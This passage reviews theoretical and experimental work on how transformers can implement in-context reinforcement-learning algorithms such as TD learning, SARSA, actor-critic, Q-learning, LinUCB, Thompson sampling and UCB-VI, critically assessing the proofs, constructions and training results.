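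The parallel is only partial, because Wang and colleagues generated a fresh chain for every task, so memorising individual tasks was never useful. The failures they observed depended on which parts of the task varied, not on how many tasks there were. Training on a fixed pool of chains and gradually enlarging the pool would test whether the TD solution also has a threshold.

### The invariant-set theorem

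Why training should arrive at TD is a harder question, and Wang and colleagues offer a partial answer for networks with one layer. They consider the average update over all tasks and trajectories, and the set of weights of the form

$$P=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&\eta\end{bmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{bmatrix}cI&0&0\\c'I&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

for any numbers $\eta$, $c$ and $c'$. Their theorem states that the set is invariant: once the weights are in it, the average update never takes them out. It assumes that the features are independent of the transitions and rewards, and that swapping feature coordinates or reversing their signs leaves the distribution of features unchanged. Features drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 satisfy both conditions.

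The proof relies on symmetry. Inside the set, the output depends on the features only through inner products, so reversing the sign of every feature changes neither the output nor the training error, but it reverses the gradient for the entries of $P$ that multiply features. Both signs are equally likely, so the average gradient for those entries is zero. Reversing the sign of one coordinate at a time shows in the same way that the off-diagonal entries of the two blocks of $Q$ have zero average gradient. Swapping coordinates shows that all the diagonal entries within a block have the same average gradient, so each block remains a multiple of the identity.

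The theorem explains much of the pattern in the trained weights, but the invariant set contains other solutions besides TD. One-layer TD corresponds to $c'=0$. The set also includes one step of the residual gradient method, where $c'=-c$, and a useless network that values every state at zero, where $\eta=0$. Wang and colleagues do not prove that training enters the set from a random start, or that it moves to $c'=0$ once inside. They leave deeper networks and the noise of individual updates to future work.

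The experiments with too little variation reinforce these doubts. Training did not find the TD solution when the features were fixed, which is expected because fixed features violate the theorem's symmetry assumption. But it also failed to find TD when the transition probabilities were fixed, which violates neither assumption, so invariance is evidently not enough for training to reach TD.

### The pretraining loss with many layers

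*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) extends the theory to deep networks but uses a more artificial prompt. Each state has its own feature coordinate, and the context lists every state once, with its true reward and the discounted average features of its successor. Those averages are the discounted true transition probabilities, so the TD network's estimate converges to the true values as the number of layers $L$ grows.

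To connect this to training, Wang, Chandra and Zhang define a loss as the size of the average training update:

$$J(\theta)=\left\|\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(Z)\right]\right\|_1$$

Here $\delta$ is the training error, such as the TD error in the training rule. The loss $J$ is zero wherever the average update is zero. They prove that $J$ approaches zero at the TD weights as $L\to\infty$, if all layers share their weights and most entries of $P$ and $Q$ are fixed in advance. The expected TD error is at most $\gamma^L$ times the largest reward, and the gradient grows no faster than $L^2$, so their product goes to zero. Since $J$ cannot be negative, the TD weights are a global minimiser in the limit.

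The theorem proves less than the term "global minimiser" suggests. $J$ measures whether training has stopped moving on average, not whether the value estimates are right. A network with $P=Q=0$ would also have $J=0$, even though it would value every state at zero, but the theorem excludes it by fixing the bottom-right entry of $P$ at 1. The proof needs only an error that shrinks rapidly and a gradient that grows slowly, so any other in-context method with those two properties would also be a minimiser. The theorem is also of little use for networks of realistic depth. With $\gamma=0.9$, the leading factor in the bound, $\gamma^L(L^2+L)/2$, is about 20 at 30 layers and drops to 0.13 only at 100.

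### Monte Carlo training yields the same weights

The experiments in the same paper are more informative. Wang, Chandra and Zhang trained 30-layer networks with shared weights on 20,000 random chains, and repeated each experiment 20 times. One version used the TD training rule. The other replaced the TD target with a Monte Carlo return, the discounted sum of rewards over 200 further simulated steps from the queried state. Both versions produced the TD weights, and the residual noise in the matrices also looked alike. The trained networks also worked on ordinary sampled trajectories, where their error fell as the context grew.

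This counts against the suspicion that a network trained with TD does TD only because it copies its training rule. The Monte Carlo target contains no value estimate for the next state, but the trained network still corrects one state's value using another's. Both rules train the network to estimate the same quantity, since the expected return from a state is its value. The theory agrees with the experiment, as the TD weights also minimise the corresponding loss for Monte Carlo training in the limit of infinite depth.

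The experiment does not establish Wang, Chandra and Zhang's further claim that "the model itself decides how to best learn from the context." The training prompts contained a table of states and their average successors but no trajectories, so there were no returns to average. This ruled out in-context Monte Carlo estimation, so the experiment did not test whether training would produce TD when both methods were possible.

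### How far the set-up favours TD

A broader version of this objection applies to all the experiments. The prompt already pairs each state with its successor, so the network can form a TD error from a fixed combination of the entries in one column. The mask gives no information about the order of the transitions, which makes it hard to add up rewards along a trajectory. Sharing weights across layers favours methods that repeat one step. In Wang, Chandra and Zhang's prompts, the context is also already a model of the task, so we cannot tell from the trained weights whether the network uses TD or a model-based calculation.

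The architecture matters. Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained a three-layer recurrent network the same way, and its value error fell over the first 1,000 tasks and then stayed low. But its error increased when they lengthened the context after training, so the network had learned something about the tasks without learning to evaluate policies in context. The comparison is not quite fair to recurrent networks, because each layer had to store the whole context in a hidden state of only four numbers.

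Still, the set-up alone does not determine the outcome. The same prompt, mask and layers can also implement the residual gradient method, but training did not produce it. The same network also failed to reach the TD solution when the tasks varied too little. The experiments therefore support the claim that training for accurate values leads a small linear-attention network to TD when the prompts present transitions in this form and the tasks are varied enough.

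Later papers relax some of these conditions. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) uses one sampled trajectory per task instead of the table of exact transition probabilities, and again finds that the TD weights minimise the pretraining loss in a limit. *Beyond Linear Attention* proves a similar theorem for softmax attention. Both papers still restrict the trainable weights to a sparse pattern that contains the TD solution, so neither proves that training would find that solution if all the transformer's weights could vary.

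## Temporal-difference accounts with softmax attention and with action choice

The evidence for the TD account comes mainly from networks that use linear attention and only estimate values. But language models use softmax attention, and an agent also has to choose actions. Two papers from May 2026 each address one of these differences.

### A TD update with softmax attention

The linear construction relies on negative attention scores, which a softmax cannot produce. In *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie and colleagues solve this by moving the subtraction out of the scores. Each context column contains the features $x(S_{k-1})$ of the state the agent left, the reward $R_k$, and two slots that start at zero. One slot holds the discounted estimate for the next state and the other the estimate for the current state. The value projection of an attention head multiplies the last three entries by 1,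 1 and −1, which gives the TD error:

$$\delta_k=R_k+\gamma v_l(S_k)-v_l(S_{k-1})$$

The attention weights then only determine how much of each TD error a state receives, and positive weights are enough for that. The resulting update, weighted softmax TD, is

$$v_{l+1}(s)=v_l(s)+\sum_{k=1}^{n}K(S_{k-1},s)\,\delta_k,\qquad K(s',s)=\frac{\exp\left(x(s')^\top x(s)\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n}\exp\left(x(S_{m-1})^\top x(s)\right)}$$

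$K$ acts as a similarity kernel, so a TD error in one state changes the estimates for states with similar features. If $K$ gave weight only to transitions that leave $s$ itself, each state's estimate would be updated using the average TD error over its own visits, as in tabular TD, which keeps a separate estimate for every state. Replacing $K$ with a scaled inner product of the features gives linear TD.

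The linear version uses a fixed scaling matrix, which cannot suit every record. Softmax avoids this problem by dividing by the total weight, which adjusts each state's update to how often the record visits that state.

A second head updates the next-state slots. The next state of one transition is the starting state of the following one, so this head moves each change one column to the left. Because the columns do not contain their successors' features, attention alone could not determine where to move the changes, so Xie and colleagues build the shift into the layer. The architecture therefore pairs each state with its successor, which the prompt did in the linear construction.

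In the two-state chain used earlier to illustrate the linear construction, with one-hot features and the terminal value held at zero, softmax attention gives each state's own transition a weight of $e/(e+1)\approx0.73$ and the other transition 0.27. After one layer the estimates for $s_1$ and $s_2$ are 0.27 and 0.73, where the linear network had 0 and 1. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so some of the reward reaches $s_1$ in the first layer even though the two states share no features. After four layers the estimates are 0.92 and 1.06, and they converge to the correct values of 0.9 and 1.

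### Convergence as layers are added

Let $M(s,s)$ be the share of its attention that state $s$ gives to transitions leaving $s$, when states appear in the record at their long-run frequencies. Each layer multiplies the error in the estimates by a matrix, and the absolute values in that matrix's row for $s$ add up to at most $2(1-M(s,s))+\gamma$. The sum is below one when

$$M(s,s)>\frac{1+\gamma}{2}$$

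Xie and colleagues assume that this contraction condition holds for every state with some margin $c>0$. They then prove that, for a long enough record and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|v_L-v_\pi\|_\infty\le(1-c)^L\|v_0-v_\pi\|_\infty+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(B'/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $B$ and $B'$ are constants. The first term shrinks geometrically with the number of layers $L$. The second is a statistical floor that falls only as the record grows. The kernel adds no bias of its own, because at the true values every transition has an expected TD error of zero, however the layer weights them.

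The condition requires more than 95 per cent of each state's attention to fall on its own transitions when $\gamma=0.9$, and more than 99.5 per cent when $\gamma=0.99$. In that range the network nearly performs tabular TD, with little sharing between similar states. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the chain above converges with a share of only 73 per cent.

A transformer can perform more updates by generating more tokens as well as by adding layers. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* proves that a linear transformer with suitable weights can perform one batch TD update for each token it generates. The error falls geometrically with the number of generated tokens until it reaches a floor set by the context length.

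### What training finds with softmax attention

Xie and colleagues also prove that the constructed weights are a global minimiser of a pretraining loss. The loss is the same as in the corresponding theorem for linear attention, so zero loss again does not guarantee accurate estimates. The loss reaches zero only in the limit where the context length $n$ goes to infinity first, followed by the number of layers $L$. The order matters because the bound includes a term proportional to $L(2+\gamma)^{2L}/n$. For ten layers and $\gamma=0.9$, the numerator is about 18 billion.

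Xie and colleagues trained three layers with shared weights on random versions of Boyan's chain, with ten transitions in each context. The training signal was the TD error of the network's value estimates. The layers could write only to the two value slots, and the attention scores could depend only on the features. Training determined the weights within those limits. The trained value projection had the same signs as the construction, positive for the reward and the next value and negative for the current value. The matrix that compares features became nearly diagonal, so it compared each feature mainly with itself.

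The attention pattern also became increasingly diagonal, with each column attending more to itself. The value projection began to resemble the construction only once these diagonal weights had reached an intermediate level. A plausible reason is that computing the TD error correctly does little to improve the estimates while attention still spreads every error over all the states.

This is weaker evidence than the weight comparisons for linear attention, because Xie and colleagues selected the checkpoint that most resembled the construction for each random seed and cut the training curves there. Training therefore passes near the TD weights, but it may not stay there. The pattern still appeared in a further experiment with a looser restriction on the scores, but to speed up that experiment they had mixed the identity matrix into the attention pattern with a weight of 68 to 80 per cent, which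 supplied much of the diagonal in advance.

The paper's conclusion leaves sampled trajectories and control to future work. Control is the larger omission, because the theorems and experiments already use contexts taken from sampled trajectories.

### SARSA and actor-critic in one attention layer

In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai return to linear attention and construct two methods that improve a policy. The first is SARSA, which applies TD learning to pairs of states and actions. If $\phi_i$ contains the features of the $i$-th pair and the estimated action value is $w^\top\phi_i$, the batch update is

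$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\delta_i\phi_i,\qquad \delta_i=r_{i+1}+\gamma w^\top\phi_{i+1}-w^\top\phi_i$$

This is a semi-gradient method, like ordinary TD. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one, so its choices improve as the estimates become more accurate.

Each transition has a column $x_i=(\phi_i,\gamma\phi_{i+1},r_{i+1})$, and a final column contains $(1,w)$. The query-key matrix turns the final column into $(-w,w,1)$, whose inner product with $x_i$ is the temporal-difference error $\delta_i$. The value matrix turns $x_i$ into $\alpha\phi_i$. Linear attention multiplies $\delta_i$ by $\alpha\phi_i$, averages the products over all transitions and adds the result to $w$, so one layer performs one SARSA update.

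The second method, actor-critic, keeps separate parameters for the values and the policy. The critic's weights $w$ estimate state values from features $\phi_V(s)$. The actor's weights $\lambda$ give action $a$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda^\top\phi_\pi(s,a))$. The two updates are

$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_i\delta_i\,\phi_V(s_i),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i\gamma^i\delta_i\,g_i$$

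Here $\delta_i$ is the TD error of the critic's state values, and $g_i$ is the direction of change in $\lambda$ that makes the chosen action more likely. Both updates use the same TD errors, so one set of attention scores is enough, and the value matrix writes to two places instead of one.

Much of the control loop stays outside the transformer. The prompt supplies $w$, whereas the TD construction for policy evaluation never stores it. The layer returns a new $w$, and ordinary code uses it to choose actions, collects the next 20 steps and builds the next prompt. The agent carries what it has learned from one prompt to the next in $w$ rather than in a growing record.

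The actor-critic prompt also contains the precomputed directions $g_i$. When Liang and Lai replaced them with the raw features of the chosen action, the average return stopped improving at about 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the exact algorithm. The critic's update was still exact, but the network could not compute $g_i$, which depends on the features of the actions the agent did not take.

*From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, by Mo, Zhao and Kong, studies Q-learning in a network that compares actions internally. Q-learning uses the highest value among all available next actions, rather than the value of the next action actually taken, so it can learn from records produced by a worse policy. A softmax layer averages the features of the candidate actions in each next state, with weights proportional to $\exp(w^\top\phi(s',a)/\tau)$, and a linear-attention layer then performs the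 update. With two actions worth 1 and 0.8 and a temperature $\tau$ of 0.1, the average value is 0.976, close to the maximum of 1.

As $\tau$ approaches zero, the update becomes ordinary Q-learning, but training becomes much harder. In the worst case near the solution, the number of gradient steps grows as $\tau^{-5}$, so halving the temperature multiplies it by 32. The network uses the comparison only to compute the learning target, and its output is again an updated $w$, not an action.

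### Training against a teacher

Liang and Lai train the SARSA network by running the exact algorithm beside it. For each random task, they start from a random $w$, collect 20 steps, and give the transformer and the algorithm the same data. The loss is half the squared distance between the new weight vectors the two produce. The next prompt uses the algorithm's vector, so the transformer's errors don't carry over into later prompts during training.

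Their theorem describes training that starts close to the right weights. Multiplying the query-key matrix by $c$ and dividing the value matrix by $c$ leaves the output unchanged, so the solutions form a curve instead of a single point. Write $\tilde w=(1,w)$. Near the solution with $c=1$, an error $U$ in the query-key matrix and an error $W$ in the value matrix change the output by approximately

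$$\alpha RU\tilde w+Wb,\qquad R=\frac1n\sum_i\phi_ix_i^\top,\qquad b=\frac1n\sum_ix_i\delta_i$$

The theorem assumes that all quantities are bounded and that the training tasks reveal every such error. The vectors $\tilde w$ and $b$ must vary in every direction across prompts, and so must the rows of $R$ for any given $w$. The two terms may cancel only along the curve. If training starts close enough to the curve, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) reduces the loss at least as fast as $e^{-2\mu t}$ for some $\mu>0$, and the weights converge to a point on the curve.

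Liang and Lai checked the conditions on 10,000 simulated prompts. The smallest eigenvalues for $\tilde w$, $R$ and $b$, which must be positive, were 0.154, 0.043 and 0.0039. The cancellation coefficient, which must be below 1, was 0.885. For $R$, they could test only a sample of values of $w$.

With these estimates and typical sizes for the features and weights, the theorem's formula gives a guaranteed region that extends less than 0.0001 from the curve. Every solution has a norm of at least 4.5, so the experiments, which started from small random weights, began far outside this region and still converged. The theorem therefore explains only the last stage of training.

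### Results on unseen tasks

The training tasks had nine states, four actions, random transitions and rewards, and a discount factor of 0.5. Liang and Lai tested the networks on 100 new tasks of the same kind, using 100 successive updates for SARSA and 3,000 for actor-critic. The table gives the average discounted return and the cosine similarity between the learned and constructed query-key matrices.

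| Training tasks | SARSA similarity | SARSA return | Actor-critic similarity | Actor-critic return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.411 | 0.30 | 0.571 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.980 | 0.37 | 0.973 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.40 | 0.993 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 1.000 | 0.41 | 1.000 | 0.39 |
| Exact algorithm | – | 0.42 | – | 0.39 |

After 500 tasks, the actor-critic network already had weights much like those of the construction but earned less than half the return of the exact algorithm. Small errors in an update rule can add up over thousands of updates, so networks with similar weights can still behave differently.

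The fully trained SARSA network also worked on a kind of task it was not trained on, a three-by-three grid with a cliff in the middle. After 100 updates, its policy reached the goal in 4.56 steps on average, the same as the SARSA algorithm. The best possible policy needs 4.50 steps, and random moves took 52.84. This supports the claim that the network applies a general update rule rather than a memorised response to its training tasks. However, the grid is small, and the discount factor of 0.5 in the main experiments makes distant rewards almost irrelevant.

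The account with softmax attention and the account with action choice have not yet been combined. When Liang and Lai repeated the SARSA training with softmax attention, the return levelled off between 0.11 and 0.14 with one or two heads, against about 0.40 for linear attention. In their prompt, the attention score has to equal the TD error, which can be negative, and a softmax cannot output negative values. Two heads with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero, matched the algorithm because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$ restores the signed score. Xie and colleagues avoid the need for negative scores by computing the error in the value projection, so the failure may be due to the layout of the prompt as much as to the softmax.

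### Discovering an update rule and being taught one

Liang and Lai's loss measures distance from the output of one particular algorithm, so their experiments do not test their conclusion that the transformer architecture "naturally favors" reinforcement-learning algorithms. The same layer could implement a residual gradient version of SARSA if its value matrix produced $\alpha(\phi_i-\gamma\phi_{i+1})$ instead of $\alpha\phi_i$. If the loss measured distance from that version's output, those weights would have zero loss and the SARSA weights would not.

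A network discovers an update rule when its training objective rewards a result that several procedures could achieve, such as accurate values, and is taught the rule when the objective is to reproduce that rule's output. The experiments of Wang, Blaser and colleagues and those of Xie and colleagues are evidence of discovery, although in both the prompt and the architecture restrict what the network can discover. The evidence is strongest where training on Monte Carlo returns still produced TD weights. Algorithm distillation is an intermediate case, because the network is trained to copy a learning algorithm's actions but must learn its own representation of what the algorithm has learned.

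Although the SARSA network was trained with a teacher, its weights match the construction, so it implements SARSA rather than merely imitating its output. A teacher does not guarantee success, as the softmax networks and the actor-critic network with raw features show. The weight match adds less evidence here than it would in a deeper network, because matching SARSA's output on sufficiently varied prompts already fixes the relevant weights of a single linear-attention layer up to the factor $c$. A deeper network could produce the same output in several ways, and the teacher's target would not determine which one it used.

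Mo, Zhao and Kong also train their network to match a teacher's output, so neither control paper tests whether a transformer would find SARSA or Q-learning without a teacher. A direct test would keep the same layer and loop but train only on the reward earned over successive prompts. The network could then use the slot for $w$ to store anything, because the objective would not require it to use the slot for action values.

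## Transformers that emulate UCB, Thompson sampling and value iteration

The networks trained to reproduce SARSA and Q-learning return updated weights, which ordinary code turns into actions. Lin and colleagues construct transformers that also handle the choice of action, reading the record of actions and rewards and outputting a probability for each available action. The three algorithms they target (LinUCB, Thompson sampling and UCB-VI) explore by sometimes choosing an option because its value is uncertain. A network that emulates them therefore has to estimate both each option's value and how uncertain that value is.

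### One history under several rules

Suppose two arms each give a reward of 1 or 0. Arm 1 has given a reward of 1 in 3 of its 4 pulls, and arm 2 in 1 of its 2. The average rewards are 0.75 and 0.5, so a greedy rule selects arm 1.

UCB1, the standard form of UCB, adds a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t/N}$ to each average, where $N$ is the number of pulls of that arm and $t=6$ is the total:

$$0.75+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 6}{4}}\approx1.70,\qquad 0.5+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 6}{2}}\approx1.84$$

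UCB1 takes arm 2, because the larger bonus for the less-tried arm outweighs its lower average.

Thompson sampling with uniform priors has a Beta(4, 2) posterior for arm 1's payout rate and a Beta(2, 2) posterior for arm 2's. It draws one rate from each and takes the arm with the higher draw. The draw for arm 2 falls below $x$ with probability $3x^2-2x^3$. Averaging this over arm 1's posterior gives the probability of choosing arm 1:

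$$3\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[x^3]=3\cdot\frac{10}{21}-2\cdot\frac{5}{14}=\frac57$$

The constants in UCB's bonus can change which arm it chooses, so a claim that a network runs UCB must specify which bonus the network computes. In their bandit experiments, Lin and colleagues use a bonus of $\sqrt{1/N}$. With this bonus, UCB scores the arms at 1.25 and 1.21 and chooses arm 1, as the greedy rule does.

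### LinUCB by accelerated gradient descent

In a linear bandit, each action has a known vector of $d$ features, $a$, and pays $\langle a,w^*\rangle$ plus noise, where $w^*$ is unknown. A reward from one action is therefore informative about others with similar features. LinUCB estimates $w^*$ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ on large weights. Write $G_t=\lambda I+\sum_{j<t}a_ja_j^\top$. The estimate and the score of action $k$ are

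$$\hat w_t=G_t^{-1}\sum_{j<t}r_ja_j,\qquad v_k=\langle a_k,\hat w_t\rangle+\alpha\sqrt{a_k^\top G_t^{-1}a_k}$$

The square root is large when past actions provide little information in the direction of $a_k$, and $\alpha$ sets its weight in the score. LinUCB takes the action with the highest score. Lin and colleagues approximate a soft version, which chooses action $k$ with probability proportional to $\exp(v_k/\tau)$ and approaches LinUCB as the temperature $\tau$ goes to zero.

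Separate arms are the special case in which each action has its own coordinate. Then $G_t$ is diagonal, and an arm with $N$ pulls and total reward $S$ has the score $S/(N+\lambda)+\alpha/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$. With $\lambda=1$ and $\alpha=2$, the two-arm history gives scores of 1.494 for arm 1 and 1.488 for arm 2. Raising $\alpha$ to 2.1 would switch the choice to arm 2.

The transformer in the construction receives two tokens per step, one listing the available actions and the other containing the chosen action and its reward. Attention is causal and applies a ReLU to the scores instead of a softmax. All the computation happens at the token for the current choice, in three stages.

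The first stage computes $\hat w_t$. Inverting a matrix directly is hard for a transformer, but minimising the ridge loss by gradient descent takes only operations that attention provides:

$$w_{l+1}=w_l-\frac{\eta}{2t-1}\Big[\sum_{j<t}\big(\langle a_j,w_l\rangle-r_j\big)a_j+\lambda w_l\Big]$$

One layer performs one step. The current token's query contains $(w_l,1)$ and the key of each past step contains $(a_j,-r_j)$, so the attention score is the prediction error. The value is $-\eta a_j$, so attention multiplies an error by a feature vector, as in the TD construction. A second head with reversed signs restores the negative errors, as in the ReLU version of SARSA. A third head uses position information to select the current token and apply the shrinkage term $\lambda w_l$.

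Plain gradient descent is slow. In the two-arm history, with $\lambda=1$ and the construction's step size of 1/2, each layer closes 5/26 of the remaining gap for arm 1 and 3/26 for arm 2. The network would need 38 layers to bring both estimates within 1 per cent of their final values, after only six pulls. Lin and colleagues therefore use accelerated gradient descent, which carries some of the previous movement into the next step:

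$$w_{l+1}=u_l-\eta\nabla L(u_l),\qquad u_{l+1}=w_{l+1}+\frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1}\,(w_{l+1}-w_l)$$

Here $L$ is the ridge loss, and $\kappa$ is the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest, which can grow in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. A fourth head and the feed-forward network perform the extra operations. Acceleration reduces the required number of layers from roughly $T$ to roughly $\sqrt T$.

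The second stage prepares the uncertainty bonus. The vector $G_t^{-1}a_k$ minimises the quadratic $\tfrac12x^\top G_tx-\langle x,a_k\rangle$, so another run of accelerated gradient descent can find it. The network does this for every available action in parallel, with four heads per action.

In the third stage, an attention layer computes the inner products $\langle a_k,\hat w_t\rangle$ and $\langle a_k,G_t^{-1}a_k\rangle$. A feed-forward network then approximates the square root of the second product with a piecewise linear function, and another adds the bonus to the predicted reward and divides the sum by $\tau$. The output softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

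### Thompson sampling and the posterior covariance

For Thompson sampling, Lin and colleagues assume a Gaussian prior on $w^*$ with variance $\lambda$ in every direction, and Gaussian noise with variance $\rho$. With $\Sigma_t=\frac{\rho}{\lambda}I+\sum_{j<t}a_ja_j^\top$, the posterior has mean $\mu_t=\Sigma_t^{-1}\sum_{j<t}r_ja_j$ and covariance $\rho\Sigma_t^{-1}$. The mean is another ridge estimate, with penalty $\rho/\lambda$, so the first stage of the LinUCB construction can compute it.

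The covariance is more difficult. A draw from the posterior has the form $\mu_t+\sqrt\rho\,\Sigma_t^{-1/2}z$, where $z$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, so the value of action $k$ under that draw is

$$\langle\mu_t,a_k\rangle+\big\langle\sqrt\rho\,\Sigma_t^{-1/2}a_k,\;z\big\rangle$$

For every action, the network must therefore compute $\Sigma_t^{-1/2}a_k$, which involves a matrix square root. It first approximates $\Sigma_t^{1/2}a_k$ using a ratio of polynomials (a Padé approximation). It then multiplies the result by $\Sigma_t^{-1}$ using accelerated gradient descent, which yields $\Sigma_t^{-1/2}a_k$.

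The network has to output the probability that each action would come out best over all possible draws of $z$, without drawing $z$ itself. The random choice of action happens outside the network. If the prior and noise variances are both 1, the history above gives arm 1 a posterior mean of 0.6 and a variance of 1/5, and arm 2 a mean of 1/3 and a variance of 1/3. The probability of choosing arm 1 is then the standard normal probability below $0.267/\sqrt{0.533}\approx0.365$, which is about 0.64. This differs from 5/7 because the prior and the noise model are different.

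With many actions, the probability has no such simple formula. The theorem assumes that a feed-forward network with $M_0$ hidden units can approximate it, but does not bound $M_0$. It also assumes that no two available actions are too similar. The construction therefore shows how a transformer can compute the inputs to the Thompson sampling probabilities, but assumes that it can approximate the probabilities from those inputs.

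### UCB-VI and the backward recursion

UCB-VI extends optimism to tasks with changing states. It applies to tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. From the record, it counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, which gives estimated transition probabilities $\hat P_h$. It then works backwards from the last step, starting with $V_{H+1}=0$. In simplified form, the recursion is

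$$Q_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{H,\;R_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)V_{h+1}(s')+b_h(s,a)\Big\},\qquad V_h(s)=\max_aQ_h(s,a)$$

The bonus $b_h(s,a)$ shrinks as the agent tries action $a$ in state $s$ more often. Because $V_{h+1}$ includes the bonuses of later steps, a rarely tried action near the end of an episode also raises the value of earlier actions that lead towards it. The agent can therefore plan its exploration several steps ahead.

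Lin and colleagues prove that a transformer with $2H+8$ layers can reproduce the action probabilities of a soft version of UCB-VI exactly. The depth depends on the horizon $H$ but not on the number of episodes $K$. The formula fits a recursion that uses two layers for each backward step, plus a fixed number of layers for counting and for the final choice. The network must be wide, however, because it needs room for every combination of step, state, action and next state. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 4,000 combinations, and with 100 episodes the bound on the feed-forward network is of the order of 40 million hidden units. The bound includes a factor of $K^2$, which matches the number of possible pairs of counts that define a transition frequency, so the network may be large enough to look up the result of every division.

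The three theorems compare as follows. The symbol $\tilde O$ leaves out logarithmic factors and constants such as the penalty and the noise level, and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error.

| | Soft LinUCB | Thompson sampling | Soft UCB-VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ | $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ | $2H+8$ |
| Numbers per token | $O(dA)$ | $\tilde O(AT^{1/4}d)$ | $O(HS^2A)$ |
| Heads per layer | at most $4A$ | $\tilde O(AT^{1/4})$ | $O(HS^2A)$ |
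| Feed-forward units | $\tilde O(d+A\sqrt{Td/(\tau\varepsilon)})$ | $\tilde O(A(T^{1/4}d+M_0))$ | $O(K^2HS^2A)$ |
| Accuracy | log-probabilities within $\varepsilon$ | log-probabilities at most $\varepsilon$ too low, with high probability | exact |

*Transformers in the Dark* (2026) gives a construction for a related problem, searching an unknown space with feedback on the states visited so far. The first layer marks the visited states, and the second passes each visited state's value estimate to its unvisited children. This construction also needs a separate coordinate for every state, so it becomes wider as the problem grows.

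### From imitation to regret

Lin and colleagues also prove a statistical theorem about networks trained by supervised pretraining. The training data consist of $n$ records, each from a different task, and an expert's action is attached to every step. The theorem applies to the network that assigns the highest likelihood to those actions.

Such a network imitates the expert's average behaviour given the record so far. If the expert is UCB, that average is UCB itself. If the expert always names the truly optimal action, the average is Thompson sampling, because the record leaves open which action is optimal. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, the theorem bounds the difference in expected total reward between the network and its target with probability at least $1-\delta$:

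$$\left|\text{reward}_{\text{network}}-\text{reward}_{\text{target}}\right|\le c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right)$$

The term $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ measures how closely the best network in the class can match the target, and the constructions bound this term. The covering number $\mathcal N$ measures how many distinguishable algorithms the class contains, and a richer class needs more data.

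The distribution ratio $\mathcal R$ measures how much the training records differ from those the target algorithm would generate. It equals 1 in algorithm distillation, because the target algorithm produced the records. Random choices can make it much larger. If the target algorithm chooses deterministically among five arms and the training records come from uniformly random choices, the ratio after 200 steps is $5^{200}$, or about $10^{140}$. If half of the training records come from the target algorithm, the ratio is at most 2.

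Adding the target's own regret gives a guarantee for the trained network. For LinUCB the total is

$$O\!\left(d\sqrt T\log T+T^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N T/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

The first term is LinUCB's regret, and the second is the regret added by imitation. The bound for Thompson sampling has nearly the same form, with an extra factor $\sqrt{\mathcal R}$ in the second term. UCB-VI's own regret is of order $H^2\sqrt{SAK}+H^3S^2A$.

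These guarantees require a lot of data. Lin and colleagues bound $\log\mathcal N$ for LinUCB by a quantity that grows as $T^{3.5}$. If we ignore all other factors, $n$ must reach $T^{6.5}$ before the second term shrinks to the size of $\sqrt T$. For $T=200$, that is about $10^{15}$ records. In their experiments, 100,000 records were enough for close imitation, so the theorem does not explain why training worked so well.

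The theorem also does little to show which algorithm a trained transformer runs. It holds for any class of algorithms that contains a good approximation to the target, not just transformers. It compares action probabilities, so a network that computed the same probabilities with a different algorithm would also satisfy it. It also assumes that training finds the network with the highest likelihood, which gradient-based training may not do.

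### How closely trained networks imitate their targets

Lin and colleagues trained a transformer with 8 layers, 4 heads and 32 numbers per token to imitate LinUCB in linear bandits with five features and ten actions. Over 200 rounds it had slightly more regret than LinUCB, but less than Thompson sampling and a rule that picks the action with the highest average reward so far. On five-armed bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, a transformer trained to imitate UCB matched UCB's regret curve, and another trained to predict the optimal arm closely followed Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling had more regret than UCB there, so the two algorithms could be told apart by their regret.

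The source of the records affected performance, as the theorem predicts, but less than in the theorem's worst case. A transformer trained on random records labeled with optimal actions closely matched Thompson sampling for about the first 30 rounds but had higher regret later. This is probably because random play rarely produces the long runs on one good arm that a competent player's record contains, so the transformer had little training on such records.

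Lee and colleagues found behavioural evidence that their transformer uses uncertainty as well as averages. When it had to choose an arm using only a fixed set of past pulls, it was less likely than the empirical-mean rule to choose one just because it had looked good in a few noisy pulls. This rules out a purely greedy mechanism but doesn't identify the algorithm, since several discount small samples.

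### Whether the constructions arise in training

Wang and colleagues object that the construction is too complicated and has no evidence from pretraining behind it, and the sizes involved support this objection. For the linear-bandit experiment, the LinUCB construction would need up to 40 heads in a layer and about 250 numbers per token, while the trained network had 4 heads and 32 numbers. The difference in depth is even greater. The trained network had eight layers, but the bound for the ridge-regression stage alone is about 990 layers at $T=200$ (about 17,300 without acceleration), assuming $\lambda=1$, features and weights of length at most 1, noise of at most 1.5 and an error of 0.01.

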